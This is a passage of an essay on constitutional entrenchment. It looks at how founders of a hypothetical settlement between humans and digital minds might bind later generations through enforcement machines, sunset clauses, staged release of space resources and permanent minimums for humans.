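Defenders of entrenchment often cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster made the comparison famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and many people have since described a constitution as a nation's way of binding itself while it is thinking clearly. Stephen Holmes argues in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988) that constitutional rules also create powers. A people cannot decide anything by vote until some rule settles who votes and how. A generation that inherits workable rules can govern without first having to write its own, and in that respect it is freer than one that has to start over.

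Holmes's argument is a good defence of part of the settlement. Somebody has to decide how to count copies before humans and digital minds can hold a vote, so the founders help later minds if they settle a reasonable rule in advance. The argument does not defend the reserve, because later minds could govern themselves well without giving humans a tenth of everything.

Elster later had doubts about his own comparison with Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he emphasises that constitution-makers often bind other people, and he cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others. The founders fit that description because they impose a constraint that falls on later minds, whereas Ulysses ordered his own restraint, endured it and heard the song.

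Rigid rules can also protect people who come later. Axel Gosseries discusses this in *The Intergenerational Case for Constitutional Rigidity* (2014), and Iñigo González-Ricoy has defended putting provisions for future generations into constitutions. A parliament that wants to borrow heavily or put off dealing with pollution may need to be bound by a rule it cannot easily repeal, because many of the people who will bear the consequences are too young to vote or not yet born. By this reasoning, the founders should entrench a ban on creating minds to live in misery, since it would restrain the founders to protect minds who had no vote. The same reasoning does not support entrenching the reserve, which restrains those minds for the founders' benefit.

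The founders can fairly reply that by year 23 they are the ones who cannot win a vote, and that protecting people in that position is another standard purpose of a constitution. Germany's Basic Law puts human dignity beyond amendment, and few Germans object to being bound by an earlier generation's decision. But a minority's weakness justifies entrenching only what it cannot safely lose, and hardly anyone thinks that every small group needs a tenth of its country.

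Some constitutions slow amendments down instead of blocking them. In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment and the next one votes on it, with an election in between. Elster values delays like this because they give passions time to cool. But if the digital population doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold during a four-year delay. A proposal that had hardly any support at first could then pass easily without anybody changing their mind. The founders could prevent this by letting only minds already running on the day of the proposal take part, though people who expected a proposal would start copying earlier.

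### Machines that keep the agreement

Judges and soldiers can refuse to enforce a law they have come to think unjust. Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots would not. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts that AI in charge of the country, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution.
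3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it reloads the original, to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Jefferson objected to the dead ruling the living even when they could do so only through written documents. Countries could bind themselves to treaties in much the same way, though the essay adds that these need not be permanent.

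Two parties who distrust each other also need a reason to trust the treaty bot. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that they build it together and make it transparent to both, which fails if one party cannot spot a flaw the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less skilled party designs the bot and the more skilled one inspects it, which fails if the less skilled party can't design a good enough bot. In year 23 humans would probably be the less skilled party, so they could design the bot and digital minds could inspect it. On the day of the settlement, later minds could do neither because they would not yet exist, so a treaty bot launched then would be the founders' own enforcement machine.

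Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They want the long-term future to depend on careful reflection. If a treaty bot guarded the 10% share, later minds could still want to reverse it but would lack the power, so their reflection would change nothing. Describing a technology is consistent with warning against hasty uses of it, and this would be a hasty use.

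The same machine could protect the procedure for revising the reserve. It could keep the electoral roll, detect secret copying, expose bribery and carry out the result even if the losers controlled the police. Jefferson thought repeal was a weak remedy because faction, corruption and unequal representation stop majorities from using it. A machine that removed those obstacles would make repeal a much stronger remedy than he believed. Repeal would be useless, however, if the machine enforced the reserve itself.

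Forethought's proposal for a nightwatchman on every interstellar probe includes a way to update the rules. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, for example, the machines in every star system would adopt it. Making the rules too hard to update could shut off moral progress, but rogue actors could rewrite them if updating were too easy. Under the proposal, updates should come from "legitimate authorities", but humans and digital minds would be arguing about whose authority is legitimate. Forethought also suggests that the machines might switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system, when the reserve would have mostly served its purpose.

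Distance makes revision harder still. News of a violation in the Andromeda galaxy would take over 2 million years to reach Earth, and news of a repeal would take as long to travel back. Once the probes have left with their instructions, a share of distant galaxies is permanent for most practical purposes, even if the settlement allows amendment, so the last good time to debate the share is before launch.

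### Sunset clauses and who has to win the vote

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, recommends such clauses for any major new law or institution, particularly on AI rights and the use of space, where he thinks nobody is yet wise enough to know what is right. He cites the success of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

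MacAskill suggests that the period could be 20 years, or that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation, which would allow for minds that live faster than humans. Suppose the reserve lapsed once digital minds had lived through as much time as 8 billion humans do in 20 years. In the running example, that would take nearly 17 years if they ran at human speed and less than seven if they ran a thousand times faster. But anyone who wanted the reserve to end could bring the date forward by buying more computers.

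A sunset clause also changes who benefits from a voting rule. In year 20, digital minds make up over 99% of the population, so under one vote per mind they could end the reserve whether or not it was due to lapse. A rule requiring separate majorities of humans and digital minds protects humans only if the reserve continues by default. If it lapses by default, digital minds can end it by refusing to renew it, and a human majority cannot stop them. A founding document that promised both a human veto and a sunset clause would therefore give humans much less protection than it appeared to.

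A default between the two would be better. If the groups failed to agree by the date, the reserve could shrink to what humans need for a secure life, and the rest could return to the common stock. Humans would then lose something in a deadlock but keep enough to live securely, and digital minds would gain less from it than if the whole reserve lapsed.

### Releasing resources slowly

The founders could also leave most resources undivided. A critic of *AI 2040* reports that its supplement on space suggests dividing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would be divided after 10 billion years.

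The first release would closely resemble the founders' reserve. If everyone alive on the day of the settlement got an equal share of it, humans would receive 99.99% of a tenth of everything. The million digital minds already running would each get the same share as a human, so they could not complain of discrimination. Minds created in year 10 would still find a tenth gone and would wait 90 years for the next release, equivalent to 90,000 years for a mind running at a thousand times human speed.

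Dividing each later release equally among whoever was running that day would restart the race to make copies. Dividing it by family would prevent that, but would reduce equality as much as sharing votes would. The critic would prefer to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and decide on each more distant shell later. This would let voters correct one round's mistakes before the next.

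MacAskill would rather delay the division itself. He fears that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", and that whichever country or company arrives first will keep what it takes indefinitely. He suggests that governments could ban some uses of space resources for a time, or agree on limits that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, depend on international agreement. He expects large-scale settlement to begin only a few years after people realise it is near, so the clause would have to be adopted early.

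How much harm a delay does depends on where it applies. In the running example, digital minds outgrow today's power supply by about year 25 and the Sun's whole output by about year 68. A ban on using solar power in space would therefore hurt them within a generation, while a ban on claiming other stars would not deprive anyone of anything they needed for more than 60 years. MacAskill has a separate reason for caution within the Solar System, because a single country or company could use the resources there to dominate everyone else. Rules on who may collect the Sun's energy would deal with that danger better than leaving that energy uncollected.

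Waiting to divide the stars is risky for humans, who would be a tiny minority by then. If a launch needed separate majorities of humans and digital minds, neither group could take a galaxy without the other's agreement, so each would have a reason to offer decent terms. But they might fail to agree. Cosmic expansion would carry some galaxies out of reach while they argued, though a century's delay is very short compared with the billions of years over which that happens.

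### A permanent minimum with the rest left open

A permanent minimum for humans would remove much of the danger in waiting. The founders would guarantee humans a comfortable living that only separate majorities could reduce, and leave everything above it to later votes. They would do better to set the minimum as an amount of power, land and materials per person, because a percentage would grow with the total stock even if people's needs did not. Humans would still vote on how to use the rest, even if they usually lost.

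This arrangement treats the two groups unequally. Humans would have a guarantee for each person, but digital minds could not safely have the same one, because copying would make the total claim unlimited. They could have a guarantee tied to lawful creation, under which every maker would set aside enough to keep a new mind running before starting it. A mind created unlawfully would still need power to live. Its maker should pay for that power, or the common stock should if the maker could not.

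A court or guardian could hear complaints from any mind, human or digital, and order a review of the settlement if a complaint was serious. The settlement could also require a review whenever one group's resources per head passed ten times the other's. Under the founders' original 10%, that would happen between years 19 and 20. Someone might make copies just to trigger a review, but they would gain only a hearing, because the copies would not be on the roll if a vote followed.

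The definition of a human would be the riskiest clause to leave open to amendment. If later voters could widen it to include emulations, copying emulations could multiply the number of guaranteed minimums without limit. If they could narrow it, they could deny people the minimum without amending the guarantee itself, for example by deciding that anyone with a brain implant was no longer human. The definition would therefore need the same protection as the minimum, and the founders would have to write it before they knew what humans might become.
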